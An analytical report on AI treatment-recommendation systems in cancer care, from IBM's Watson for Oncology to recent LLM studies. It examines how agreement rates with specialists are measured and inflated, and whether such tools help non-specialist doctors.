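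According to the documents, the training was at fault. One or two doctors had trained the program on a small number of invented cases that engineers had compiled, and nobody had used statistics to decide how many cases it needed. STAT's earlier figure of a couple of dozen trainers could still be right if each worked on only one or two cancers.

Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the invented cases by saying that it had started with real patients, but that old cases do not always reflect the newest standards of care and invented ones can cover more treatment options. The argument has merit because the program was learning the doctors' preferences rather than the patients' outcomes, so it could learn as much from an invented patient as from a real one. But a small set of invented cases may omit the unusual combinations that make a standard drug dangerous. If no training case included a patient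 with severe bleeding, the program might never learn to treat bleeding as a reason to avoid the drug.

The hospital also said it believed the unsafe recommendations came from system tests and that no patient had received them. IBM told Fortune that the report was not "an accurate or timely representation" (Morris, 2018, *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*). The company pointed to 11 software releases in the past year, which had added national guidelines for several cancers, and said the program now covered 13 cancers. Both replies could be true, but the slides still show that the program could make a mistake of the most dangerous kind and that IBM knew this while selling it. Neither the replies nor the slides give an error rate, so they do not show how often the program was wrong.

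In August 2018, Kelly responded to a critical article in The Wall Street Journal by writing that research and user feedback had repeatedly shown that Watson helped oncologists make better decisions. But the two examples that Healthcare Innovation reproduces, from the Department of Veterans Affairs and the University of North Carolina, are about Watson for Genomics, a different product that interpreted tumour mutations.

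IBM had discontinued Watson for Oncology by July 2021, when The New York Times looked back at Watson. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health’s stumble and possible fall* dates the end to 2020, but its source is the same newspaper article. In January 2022 the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022) announced that it would buy data and analytics products from Watson Health, and Watson for Oncology was not among those it listed. The price was reportedly more than $1 billion (Ridley, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*).

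Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, told the Times he had advised the company to start with narrower tasks, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug. Colleagues told him he did not understand. A large advantage of such a task is that someone can count the program's mistakes, because it is usually clear soon enough whether the patient has reacted badly.

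### Cancer questions for today's AI tools

Doctors no longer have to wait for a hospital to buy a cancer program. In 2026 Medscape, a medical information company that has its own AI tool, analysed a sample of millions of queries from nine countries and found that cancer was the most-searched disease area in every one. Maurie Markman, a Medscape contributor and an oncologist at City of Hope, an American cancer centre, says in *How AI Could Help Doctors Across the Cancer Care Team* (2026) that most of the doctors who ask are family doctors, general internists and other non-oncologists.

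Markman argues, much as Rhee does, that AI could bring together drug approvals, trial results, published studies and expert opinion for a doctor who could not remember or quickly find them all. He compares using it to asking a colleague in the next room for a quick opinion, and says it makes you a better doctor. But he insists that the doctor must make the decision, and calls letting the AI make it "cognitive surrender". IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering attached the same condition to Watson, though it is hardest to meet for the non-specialists Markman describes.

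The need has grown since IBM made its offer. Medscape cites a rise in the number of cancer drugs given regular approval, from 26 in 2006–2010 to 115 in 2021–2025. Even a specialist may struggle to keep up. But Medscape has a commercial interest in concluding that doctors need AI for cancer, and a count of queries measures demand for answers, not their accuracy. Some of the questions are also easier than choosing a regimen. Markman gives the example of a patient who asks her family doctor what he thinks of the oncologist's plan. The family doctor may only need to understand the plan well enough to discuss it.

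Watson for Oncology chose among treatments that its trainers had considered, for a limited list of cancers. A tool built on an LLM can write its own answer to a question about almost any cancer, and may recommend a combination of drugs that no specialist has ever approved. It can work from free-text notes, which might have spared Chin's team a lot of trouble. But it may answer the same question differently on another day, as ChatGPT did in the chest pain study.

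Developers can narrow this freedom by having an LLM search a cancer society's guidelines and answer only from the passages it finds, with links for the doctor. Such an assistant can use a new guideline as soon as the society adds it, without the months of training sessions that Watson needed. But it can still pick the wrong passage or misapply the right one. Guidelines also give the least detail on patients whose cancer has progressed despite the standard treatments, a gap that Watson's trainers had to fill themselves. Developers can also divide the preparation of a case for a tumour board among several LLM agents. One might summarise the record while another looks for suitable trials. An error in the summary may then affect every later step, including the specialists' discussion.

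A doctor using Watson could know whose opinion she was getting, whereas an LLM's answer draws on a vast range of text and doesn't come from any identifiable group of specialists. Medscape itself cites a 2024 review in which about a third of ChatGPT's cancer treatment recommendations did not fully match the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. That finding concerns older models, and newer ones may well do better.

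## Does agreement with specialists show that a system is an expert?

A program can agree with specialists about most patients and still give worse advice than they do. IBM nonetheless advertised Watson for Oncology by citing how often it agreed with doctors. Reported rates of agreement range from about 22% to more than 90%, partly because researchers counted matches differently and left out different patients. A panel in Bangkok judged Watson's recommendations and the doctors' decisions without knowing which was which, and found Watson's unacceptable more often. Studies that compare LLMs with tumour boards or guidelines report a similarly wide range of agreement.

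### How researchers count agreement

In a typical study, researchers take patients whose treatment a tumour board has already chosen, enter their details into Watson, and look for the board's choice on Watson's colour-coded list. A green ("recommended") treatment always counts as agreement, and many studies also count orange ("for consideration"). Treatments that are red or missing from the list count as disagreement.

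*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies of 2,463 patients from China, India and South Korea. Tumor boards chose a treatment that Watson had marked green ("recommended") for 52.7% of them. The paper's overall agreement figure of 81.5% also counts orange treatments ("for consideration") and covers only eight of the studies. Its breakdown by cancer stage adds up to 84.2% for the same patients, so one of the two figures must be wrong.

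Seven of the studies reported figures for every colour. Of their 1,738 patients, 55% received a treatment that Watson had marked green, 29% one marked orange and almost 10% one marked red. Another 6% received a treatment that Watson did not list.

Three hospital studies show how much the rule for counting agreement matters. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) covers advanced stomach cancer at a hospital in Incheon, South Korea. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) comes from the same hospital. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) covers stomach cancer in Qingdao, China.

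| Study | Patients | Green only | Green or orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Tian and colleagues | 235 | 43.0% | 54.5% |

Counting Watson's orange options as agreement roughly doubles the agreement rate in Incheon. It adds much less in Qingdao, where 39% of patients received a treatment that was not on Watson's list.

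Rates at other hospitals differed even more. For stomach cancer, Choi and colleagues cite conference reports of 78% in Thailand and 22% in China. They also cite 90% for 638 breast cancer patients at Manipal Hospitals in India. The Danish hospital that dropped Watson had tested it on 31 invented patients. Its doctors fully agreed with the advice for about a third of them, found it acceptable for another third and thought it seriously flawed for the rest. Counting acceptable advice as agreement would have doubled this hospital's rate also.

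### What raises the rate

Counting orange options as agreement makes agreement easy because guidelines usually allow several regimens. If a guideline permits five and Watson colours two of them green and two orange, a doctor who picks one of the five at random will agree with Watson 80% of the time. In the colorectal study, the board followed the main US guidelines for 97% of patients and Watson did so for about 90%. Yet Watson coloured the board's choice green for only 46%, which gives an idea of how much room guidelines leave.

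Leaving out difficult cases also raises the agreement rate. Tian and colleagues excluded 63 patients whose cases Watson did not cover. Counting them as disagreements would have lowered the rate from 54.5% to 43%. A Chinese lung cancer study in the meta-analysis excluded 33 of 182 patients for the same reason and reported 65.8% agreement. Counting those patients as disagreements would have lowered it to about 54%. Choi and colleagues excluded very frail patients and those whose cancer had progressed despite drug treatment. Non-specialists probably need the most help with patients like these.

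The mix of patients affects the agreement rate even without exclusions. Counting both green and orange options as agreement, boards and Watson agreed on 91% of colorectal cancers at stages I to III and 75% at stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant organs. A hospital that sees more early cancers would report a higher rate with the same program. Lung cancer was an exception, with more agreement at stage IV.

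Tian and colleagues mention an earlier breast cancer study in which doctors' agreement with Watson rose from 77% to 93% after they reconsidered the cases on which they had disagreed with it. Some of the doctors may have had good reasons to change their minds, such as new evidence. But reconsidering only the disagreements cannot lower the rate, and the doctors might also have changed their minds about some of the cases on which they had agreed with Watson.

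Doctors may also have seen Watson's list before they decided. Choi and colleagues write that the board referred to Watson's options when it made its final decision, although they also write that it had reviewed the cases beforehand. If the doctors saw the list first, some of the agreement could be due to automation bias, the deference that earlier experiments measured.

### Why boards and Watson disagreed

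Most of the disagreements that researchers explained had little to do with who knew more about cancer. In the study by Choi and colleagues, 38 patients received a treatment that Watson had not marked green. After surgery, 19 of them received S-1, a chemotherapy drug that is standard in Korea but not in the United States. Another 11 had metastatic cancer and received a different drug combination, apparently because national insurance did not cover the one Watson recommended. Three patients wanted to join a clinical trial, and three refused a drug they would have had to pay for. Only two disagreements were due to the patient's medical history. One of these patients had responded well to an earlier regimen, so the board chose it again.

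S-1 also explains much of the disagreement in Qingdao, where doctors draw on Japanese guidelines. Of the 107 patients for whom the board's and Watson's recommendations differed, 55 received S-1 with oxaliplatin. Tian and colleagues calculate that if Watson had listed this combination, concordance would have risen from 54.5% to 77.9%. That would have made the program more useful in Qingdao but no better at assessing individual patients.

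Price and supply caused disagreements too. Zhou and colleagues report that Watson recommended trastuzumab for breast cancers that respond to it, but that many Chinese patients had to start with chemotherapy because trastuzumab was too expensive. Some other drugs on Watson's list were not yet on sale in China.

Age is a more medical reason for boards and Watson to disagree. According to Kim and colleagues, Watson did not recommend oxaliplatin to colorectal cancer patients over 70 because the drug can damage nerves. Zhou and colleagues combined two Korean studies and found that boards chose the treatments Watson recommended, which it marks green, less often for patients over 70. However, Kim and colleagues found no clear difference by age in their own 69 patients.

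A few disagreements involved danger to the patient. Zhou and colleagues describe a patient with stage III lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended the standard chemotherapy and radiotherapy, but the doctors treated the tuberculosis first because they feared that the cancer treatment would let it spread and quickly kill the patient. In another case, Watson ruled out a chemotherapy combination because a blood test suggested poor kidney function. The board repeated the test a week later, got a better result and gave the combination. Each of these cases lowers the concordance rate by the same amount as a case in which the doctors simply preferred S-1.

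### What a concordance rate leaves open

When Watson's recommendation matches the treatment a board of specialists has chosen, the board gains no new information about which treatment to give, and if the choice is bad, the match is falsely reassuring. Watson can improve on the specialists' choice only when its recommendation differs, but the difference does not show which is right. A developer who aims for 100% concordance is therefore aiming for a program that never improves on the specialists' choices.

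Programs with the same concordance rate can also differ widely in accuracy. Suppose each patient has one right treatment, a board chooses it for 85 of 100 patients, and a program agrees with the board on 80. In the worst case, all 15 of the board's errors are among those 80 patients. The program shares those errors and is wrong about the other 20 patients, so it is right for only 65. In the best case, all 15 of the board's errors are among the other 20 patients, and the program is right about those 15. It is then right for 95 patients, 10 more than the board.

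More generally, if *c* is the concordance rate and *d* is the share of patients for whom the doctors are right, the program's accuracy must satisfy

*c* + *d* − 1 ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |*c* − *d*|

The range of possible accuracy for the program is narrow only if the doctors are nearly always right or the program nearly always agrees with them. If it nearly always agrees with them, it is about as accurate as they are, however good or bad they are. Researchers could narrow the range further by finding out which was right when the program and the doctors disagreed.

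### The panel in Bangkok

Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions*, compared Watson's advice with treatments that doctors at Bumrungrad International Hospital had chosen without seeing it. The patients had breast, colon, rectal or lung cancer, and their doctors had chosen the treatments in 2017 or 2018. Trained nurses entered each patient's details into Watson, and an oncologist checked the entries. The researchers then paired the treatment the doctors had given with a green (recommended) option from Watson. Some patients had more than one green option, so there were 313 pairs.

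The two treatments were identical in 166 pairs (53%). The researchers hid the source of each treatment in the other 147 pairs and gave them to a panel of experienced oncologists from the same hospital, who agreed on a verdict for each pair.

| Panel's verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable and about equally good | 21 |
| Both acceptable, Watson's better | 18 |
| Both acceptable, the doctors' better | 14 |
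| Only Watson's acceptable | 19 |
| Only the doctors' acceptable | 47 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

Watson's option was unacceptable in 75 of the 313 pairs (24%), and the doctors' treatment was unacceptable in 47 (15%). In the 147 disagreements, the panel preferred the doctors' treatment in 61, Watson's in 37 and neither in 49. The doctors did better overall, but a hospital that assumed their treatment was better in every disagreement would have been wrong more often than right.

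Watson did worse than the doctors on lung cancer and about the same on breast cancer. The panel judged Watson's option unacceptable in 24 of 88 lung cancer pairs and the doctors' treatment unacceptable in nine. For breast cancer, it judged Watson's option unacceptable in 36 of 126 pairs and the doctors' treatment in 33. In one breast cancer case, the doctors had prescribed a hormone drug without radiotherapy, while Watson recommended doxorubicin with cyclophosphamide, then paclitaxel. The panel favoured Watson's regimen because the patient had a large tumour that needed chemotherapy. In a lung cancer case, the panel rejected Watson's combination as too toxic for a 75-year-old and accepted the treatment the patient's doctors had chosen.

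The 24% and 15% rest on the assumption that every identical pair was acceptable, because the panel never saw those pairs. The panel rejected the doctors' treatment in about a third of the pairs it did see, so it would probably have rejected some of the identical ones. If it had rejected 10% of them, the shares would be about 29% and 20%. The gap between Watson and the doctors would stay the same, because rejecting an identical treatment would count equally against both.

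A bigger problem is that the panel defined "acceptable" as consistent with the hospital's own practice, which gives the hospital's doctors an advantage over a program trained in New York. Some of the Watson options that the panel judged unacceptable may have been good treatments that Bumrungrad did not use. The panel also met in 2019 and rejected some of both Watson's and the doctors' treatments because practice had changed.

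Other features of the study favoured Watson. The researchers included only patients for whom Watson's options were available in Thailand, which removed a cause of disagreement that is common elsewhere. IBM funded the study, and some of its staff were co-authors. These features make the unfavourable result more credible, but they are also a reason to be cautious about the paper's claim that Watson often performed at the level of the panel. That claim relies largely on the identical pairs, which the panel did not review.

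### Where there is no specialist to agree with

The case for concordance is stronger in hospitals that lack specialists. A program that only repeats what a specialist would say is of little use to that specialist, but it could be very useful to a doctor who has no specialist to ask. Even the Danish doctors who were disappointed with Watson thought it might help departments with less expertise. Tian and colleagues make a similar argument for small hospitals in China.

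This is a good reason to want a program that matches specialists. But a rate that counts orange options exaggerates what a non-specialist would gain. When a board picks an orange treatment, its specialists have judged that it suits the patient better than the green ones. A non-specialist sees the same list but doesn't know which option the specialists would pick. If she always chose green, her agreement with specialists would be closer to the 55% in the meta-analysis than to the 84%, though many of the mismatches would be acceptable alternatives.

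The Bangkok results give a more useful estimate for a non-specialist. Assuming the identical pairs were acceptable, 76% of Watson's green options were acceptable, compared with 85% of the doctors' treatments. Advice of that quality might still be better than what a non-specialist would choose alone, but none of these studies tested non-specialists, with or without Watson.

The agreement rate might also be lower in her hospital. In Bangkok, an oncologist checked the data entry, and in Qingdao two senior physicians did. A small hospital may have nobody to notice if a nurse enters the wrong stage or leaves out an old heart scan.

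### Longer survival in Qingdao

A study of patients' outcomes could in principle avoid having to decide whose judgement to trust. Tian and colleagues followed their 235 patients until January 2019. Those whose treatment matched a green or orange option survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. After adjustment for cancer stage and two features of the tumour, the matched patients' risk of dying at any given time was 63% lower (hazard ratio 0.374, 95% confidence interval 0.220 to 0.634). The abstract gives the unadjusted hazard ratio of 0.312, which is a larger reduction.

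The comparison does not show that following Watson prolongs life, because the board chose every treatment without it and the researchers entered the cases afterwards. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's recommendations were also less ill at the start. About 21% of them had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8% of the others. Adjusting for stage removes some of this difference, but the researchers did not adjust for general fitness or previous treatment. Doctors may depart from standard treatment for patients who are frail or have already failed to respond to it.

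The treatments are another reason for doubt. About half of the unmatched patients received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues, citing earlier research, describe as similarly safe and effective. If that is right, replacing it with one of Watson's options could hardly have added more than a year to the average patient's life. Most patients were also still alive when the study ended, so the survival averages depend partly on how long the researchers followed each group.

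To find out whether Watson's advice improves survival, researchers would have to assign patients at random to doctors who use it and doctors who do not.

### LLMs against boards and guidelines

The newest systems are tested in the same ways, with the same difficulties. In *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, Babic, Umihanic and colleagues (2026) compared four LLMs with the tumour board of a hospital in Tuzla, Bosnia and Herzegovina. They gave each model the relevant guidelines and the details of 151 patients with newly diagnosed melanoma, a skin cancer. Four oncologists then rated how strongly they agreed that each recommendation matched the board's decision.

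The ratings were 94.4% favourable for ChatGPT-4o and 93.5% for ChatGPT-5 Thinking, compared with 81.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 79.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. But the board had recommended surgery alone for 67.6% of the patients, so a program that always answered "surgery alone" would have matched it about two-thirds of the time. The paper's example prompt even lists the operations the patient had already had. The models differed more when patients might need drug treatment, after surgery or because the cancer had spread. Those are also the decisions on which a non-specialist is most likely to want advice.

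Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave nine LLMs a much harder test in their preprint, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. It covered 2,005 cancer decisions, 1,586 from US guidelines and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the guideline questions, with 37.2% fully correct, while GPT-5.5 scored 30.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 15.8%. For 35.7% of the guideline questions, no model gave a correct answer.

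The models did worst when they had to work out which part of a guideline applied. If a woman with breast cancer develops tumours in her brain, for example, her doctor has to turn from the section on drug treatment to the one on brain metastases. All nine models failed 77% of the questions that required switching sections like this, but only 22% of those that required choosing between treatments within the right section. A non-specialist might easily miss that the wrong section was used, because the recommended drug could be standard for the patients that section covers.

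Some models also recommended action too soon. In about 21% of the guideline questions, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so when they should have asked for more information, or before confirming that the patient was eligible. The other seven did so in 4% to 8%. The doctor of the patient with the weak heart needs a program that asks about the missing scan before it recommends doxorubicin.

The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Software compared each answer with a stored one, and many answers it did not count as correct earned partial credit. Two oncologists reviewed a sample and agreed with the software's verdicts 93% of the time, so the marking was at least consistent with expert opinion. The colorectal cases are less informative because the "correct" answer was whatever the patient's doctors had done, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. On 66% of these cases, no model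 was correct, but a model that disagreed with an unusual decision was not necessarily wrong.

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. Oncologists rated its agreement with the melanoma board favourably 81% of the time, but it got only 23% of Zhang and colleagues' guideline questions fully right. A hospital that saw only one of these results could badly misjudge the model.

Breast cancer is closer to the opening example. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, 2026) tested LLMs on 72 real cases from a private clinic in Brazil. In some systems, several copies of a model divided the work, searched the medical literature and checked the draft. Answers earned points for desirable content and lost them for unsafe or unsuitable content. The best system, built on Claude Opus 4.8, earned 59% of the available points. Across all the systems, scores were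 highest for stage I cancers and lowest for stage III cancers, which often require doctors to coordinate drugs, surgery and radiotherapy.

Those scores depend heavily on other LLMs. One wrote the marking criteria after seeing the decisions of the patients' doctors, and an LLM also did the marking. The preprint has more convincing evidence from an oncologist who checked, claim by claim, ten answers from one of the better systems, built on Gemini 3.5 Flash. The oncologist found 75 errors, including 15 wrong or imprecise recommendations and 12 missing ones. In another 17 cases the recommendation was right but the reason given was wrong. Each answer took an average of about an hour and 35 minutes to check. Few doctors could spend that long, and a non-specialist would probably need longer and find fewer of the errors.

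## Does a recommender close the gap between non-specialists and specialists?

Non-specialists change many of their treatment choices when they see a recommender's advice. In the few studies that have tested this, their scores then approach or exceed those of more expert doctors. It is less clear that they choose better treatments, because the most direct test scored doctors against the recommender's own recommendations. Even a good recommender can narrow the average gap while leaving non-specialists much worse than specialists at catching its mistakes.

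### Breast cancer decisions with and without Watson

*Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to testing IBM's promise. The researchers wrote case descriptions of 88 postmenopausal women with breast cancer, chosen at random from the records of a cancer centre in Hackensack, New Jersey. Of the 13 oncologists from the centre who took part, three specialised in breast cancer, four mainly treated other solid tumours, and six treated blood cancers. They chose treatments from the descriptions alone, then saw Watson's coloured options and chose again. The screen also showed the treatments that American doctors had most often given to similar patients, with survival rates, from a database run by the company Cota.

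The ten non-specialists chose a treatment that Watson accepted (green or orange) in 75.5% of their decisions before seeing the screen and 95.3% afterwards. The breast cancer specialists went from 89.7% to 88.5%. McNamara and colleagues conclude that the system improved the non-specialists' decisions, and on these figures it more than closed the 14-percentage-point gap between them and the specialists.

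But the score measures agreement with Watson, so a non-specialist who switched from a sound regimen to a worse one on Watson's list would have counted as an improvement, and a specialist who rightly refused a bad recommendation would have counted as a failure. No independent reviewer judged any of the choices, which matters because the panel in Bangkok rejected many of Watson's breast cancer options.

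The treatments that Watson marked red ("not recommended") show the problem most clearly:

| Doctors | Decisions | Chose red without Watson | Chose red with Watson | Changed their decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer specialists | 78 | 10.3% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Other solid tumour oncologists | 105 | 24.8% | 8.6% | 39.0% |
| Blood cancer doctors | 234 | 24.4% | 3.0% | 39.3% |

With Watson's help, the two non-specialist groups together chose a red treatment in 4.7% of decisions, less than half the specialists' rate. Their choices were closer to Watson's recommendations than to the specialists' choices. The blood cancer doctors, whose field was furthest from breast cancer, were closest to Watson. It seems more likely that they knew too little to disagree with it than that they chose breast cancer treatments better than the specialists did, as they would have if Watson was always right.

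About 12 points of the non-specialists' 20-point improvement were probably a real gain. The non-specialists started out choosing a red treatment 24.5% of the time, while the specialists chose one in 12.1% of the 223 decisions they made without help. The first 12 points therefore brought the non-specialists level with the specialists, and the other seven or so took them below the specialists' rate. However, equal rates don't guarantee that both groups chose red treatments for the same patients.

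Seven of the 88 patients accounted for 16 of the specialists' 27 red choices. One was a 64-year-old whose cancer had returned in the chest wall. The cancer was HER2-positive, meaning it carried a protein that the drug trastuzumab targets. Watson recommended hormone treatment, while both specialists who judged the case chose chemotherapy with trastuzumab. Another was an 85-year-old with cancer in five lymph nodes. Watson again recommended hormone treatment, and all three specialists chose the same chemotherapy. Hormone treatment may have been the better choice for this patient, since chemotherapy is hard on someone who is 85. Seeing Watson's advice did not change the specialists' minds about these seven patients.

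The non-specialists seem to have been easier to persuade. If the seven patients made up the same share of their 339 decisions as of the full set of 88, they accounted for about 27 decisions. The non-specialists made only 16 red choices in total after seeing the screen. So in at least 11 of those 27 decisions, they would have chosen a treatment that Watson accepted and that at least two specialists had not chosen.

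They also dropped at least 67 of their 83 initial red choices, or 81%, and finished with 16. McNamara and colleagues cite another study, in which an online tool showed oncologists how experts would treat metastatic breast cancer. Of those whose first choice differed from the experts', 51% said they would change it. The comparison is loose, because the cases differed and oncologists may not do what they say they would, but 81% is a high rate of deference compared with the earlier experiments.

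The Cota data suggest that the non-specialists deferred to Watson even more often. For 17 of the 88 patients, Watson marked red, or advised against, the treatment that doctors in the database had most often given to similar patients. The non-specialists would have seen this conflict on the screen, and their final choice was so rarely a red treatment that they must usually have sided with Watson.

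The unaided scores may also be too low, because the doctors did not have time to research each case as they might in their own clinic. There, an oncologist who rarely sees breast cancer could check a guideline or call a colleague. A fairer test would have given one group Watson and another a guideline. The study also had no group that reconsidered its first answers without Watson.

The researchers had an interest in the result. They came from the cancer centre, Cota and IBM Watson Health, and one of them was Andrew Norden, who had compared Watson to a parachute. The cancer centre belonged to the New Jersey hospital group that was already using a version of the program. One of its three specialists had practised five years earlier at Memorial Sloan Kettering, which trained Watson. She chose Watson's green option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the other two. The difference could be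 chance, but it would also be expected if agreement with Watson depends partly on where a doctor learned her habits.

### When a guideline sets the right answer

In *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Clinical Decision Support System on Treatment Decisions* (Xu, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2020), ten oncologists recommended treatment for 1,977 Chinese patients with metastatic breast cancer or a high risk of relapse, an average of 198 patients each, before and after seeing an AI system's options. The researchers then checked the decisions against a standard from outside the software, the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network.

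The oncologists changed their decision for 105 patients, or 5%. Adherence to the guidelines rose by 0.5%, which is about ten patients if that figure is in percentage points. Most of the changes therefore either didn't affect adherence or cancelled each other out. Adherence also doesn't measure whether an oncologist moved from a good option to a better one.

More experienced oncologists were no less likely to change their minds, which seems to contradict the results from Hackensack. But Xu and colleagues measured experience in years, and an oncologist can practise for 20 years without treating much breast cancer. If their ten oncologists treated it regularly, the two studies agree quite well, because the breast cancer specialists in Hackensack changed only 6.4% of their decisions.

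The oncologists cited the options themselves as their reason for 63% of the patients whose treatment they changed. For another 23%, or about 24 patients, they cited something about the patient that the system had highlighted. Such a reminder could help a non-specialist even if the system ranked treatments poorly, since she may be able to account for a weak heart once she is alerted to it.

Four authors worked for IBM, including Kyu Rhee, who had promoted Watson for the company. The modest result is more believable because they had an interest in a stronger one.

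Even specialists do not always improve a decision when they change it. *Artificial intelligence as treatment support in breast cancer*, a 2025 review, describes a different system, which encoded three sets of breast cancer guidelines as rules. When members of a tumour board changed a decision after using it, the new decision was better in 75% of cases. The share of changes that are improvements matters far more for a non-specialist who changes 39% of her decisions than for a specialist who changes 5%.

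### Junior and mid-level doctors with a liver cancer model

The evidence from an LLM for liver cancer is less favorable than its developers suggest. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on about 28,000 American cases. Another LLM expanded the registry entries for these cases into notes resembling hospital records. The trained model reads a patient's notes and returns a ranked list of treatments with reasons. Three residents, with one to five years of practice, and four attending physicians, with five to ten, ranked treatments for 60 patients. At least two weeks later, they ranked them again with the model's output beside the notes.

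Three senior specialists picked the 60 cases, and a panel of three senior specialists agreed on the correct ranking for each.

| | Residents alone | Residents with the model | Attendings alone | Attendings with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 63.3% | 73.0% | 66.7% | 63.2% | 79.2% |
| Correct treatment in top two | 72.5% | 86.8% | 80.0% | 88.3% | 88.3% |

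The residents overtook the attendings, partly because the attendings got slightly worse. Over 60 cases per doctor, the residents together made about 17 more correct first choices, and the attendings together made about eight fewer. Seven doctors are too few to tell whether either change would happen again. Both groups would have scored higher if they had copied the model's first choice every time. The same was true of the physicians with GPT-4 in the earlier trials.

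Cui and colleagues emphasise the larger gains seen when second and third choices are counted. Some of these gains probably came from longer lists, because the model gave residents more treatments to name. The residents' unaided score was 72.5% whether the researchers counted their top two or their top three treatments, which suggests that they often named no third option or a useless one. The first-choice score matters most because patients usually get that treatment first.

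One of the paper's examples suggests that an answer scored as wrong may be nearly as good as the one scored as right. An attending wanted to treat a small liver tumour with ablation, which destroys it in place, often with heat. The attending switched to surgery after the model ranked it first, and the score rose from 0 to 1. Yet the model's explanation listed ablation as a reasonable alternative, with survival comparable to surgery or slightly worse. The developers had also built the model around Chinese guidelines, and the panel's answers had to be consistent with guidelines too, so a doctor who followed another country's guidelines might have lost marks for good choices.

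The attending in that example took 79 seconds alone and 18 with the model. On average, attendings took 59 seconds alone and 27 with the model. The researchers present this as greater efficiency, and it may be, but the doctors may also have been faster because they had seen the same patients two weeks earlier. They may equally have checked less, since half a minute is not long to verify the treatment of a patient with liver cancer.

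The study cannot show that residents with the model match senior specialists, because no senior specialist ranked the cases with the model's help and senior specialists supplied the right answers.

### Stroke decisions outside cancer care

The largest gains for non-specialists come from stroke care, where a doctor has to choose quickly and from fewer options. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, gave 12 physicians the records of patients with a suspected stroke. For each patient, the physicians either chose a treatment (a clot-dissolving drug, removal of the clot through a catheter, or standard medical treatment) or concluded that the patient hadn't had this kind of stroke. For some patients, they also saw an LLM system's recommendation and reasoning. The study counted the final decision of the hospital's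 multidisciplinary team as the right answer.

Accuracy was 73.1% without the LLM and 88.6% with it. Junior non-specialists went from 60.0% to 84.6%, senior non-specialists from 66.7% to 85.0%, and junior specialists from 66.7% to 83.3%. The two most expert physicians improved too little for the result to be statistically significant. So non-specialists with the LLM did about as well as junior specialists with it, and much better than junior specialists alone.

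The unaided scores are surprisingly low. Of the 161 patients, 112 received standard medical treatment, so a physician who always chose it would have matched the team for about 70% of patients, but would have denied urgent treatment to everyone who needed it. Without the LLM, the non-specialists were less accurate than this physician would have been. Their scores may reflect the difficulty of judging strangers from a paragraph of text as much as their clinical skill.

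The physicians' aided scores were close to the system's own. In an earlier test by Yan and colleagues on 1,920 patients and published cases, the same model was right 83% of the time. Physicians who accepted all its answers would score about the same. The results could therefore reflect good judgement or hardly any, and the accuracy figures do not separate the patients for whom the system was right from those for whom it was wrong.

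The number of decisions in the study is also unclear. Yan and colleagues state that a single physician judged each patient, which would give 161 decisions, but their confidence interval for the improvement is far too narrow for that number. It would fit roughly 2,000 decisions, about as many as 12 physicians would make if each judged all 161 patients. The improvement is large enough to remain credible despite this uncertainty about the design, but the interval may overstate how precisely it was measured.

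The four studies used four different judges:

| Study | Who set the right answer | Less expert doctors | More expert doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamara and colleagues | Watson | 75.5% to 95.3% | 89.7% to 88.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | US guidelines | No separate figure | Up 0.5% for all ten oncologists |
| Cui and colleagues | Three senior specialists | 63.3% to 73.0% | 66.7% to 63.2% |
| Yan and colleagues | The hospital's stroke team | 60.0% to 84.6% | 66.7% to 83.3% |

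In the last row, the more expert doctors are only junior specialists. The biggest gain for cancer treatment was also assessed in the weakest way.

### What image reading adds

In image reading, where the right answer is more certain, studies differ on whether beginners gain most from AI. Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, found that beginners gained most when doctors judged skin lesions with AI support. Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, found that experience did not predict which of 140 radiologists benefited.

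Both results make sense if experience matters only because it affects how accurate doctors are and how willing they are to change their answers. Doctors who make more mistakes have more to gain from good advice. But years in practice may be a poor guide to how many mistakes a doctor makes, as they were for the dermatologists who kept their wrong answers. Specialty is probably a better guide in cancer treatment, where a blood cancer doctor may never have prescribed the regimen in question.

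Experiments can make the gain look safer than it is when they give doctors only correct advice. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) asked 231 physicians in Turkish emergency departments, about half of them general practitioners, to look for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. In 339 readings of subtle cases, the physicians first answered that there was none. After an AI system marked the collapse, they ordered a CT scan in 211 of these readings (62%).

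Doctors of every grade switched to the correct advice at a high rate. However, the experiment included no X-rays that the AI had misread, so it can't show how often the same doctors would have followed a false alarm or a false all-clear. The decision was also easy to reverse, because a CT scan would have shown which reading was correct before anyone treated the patient.

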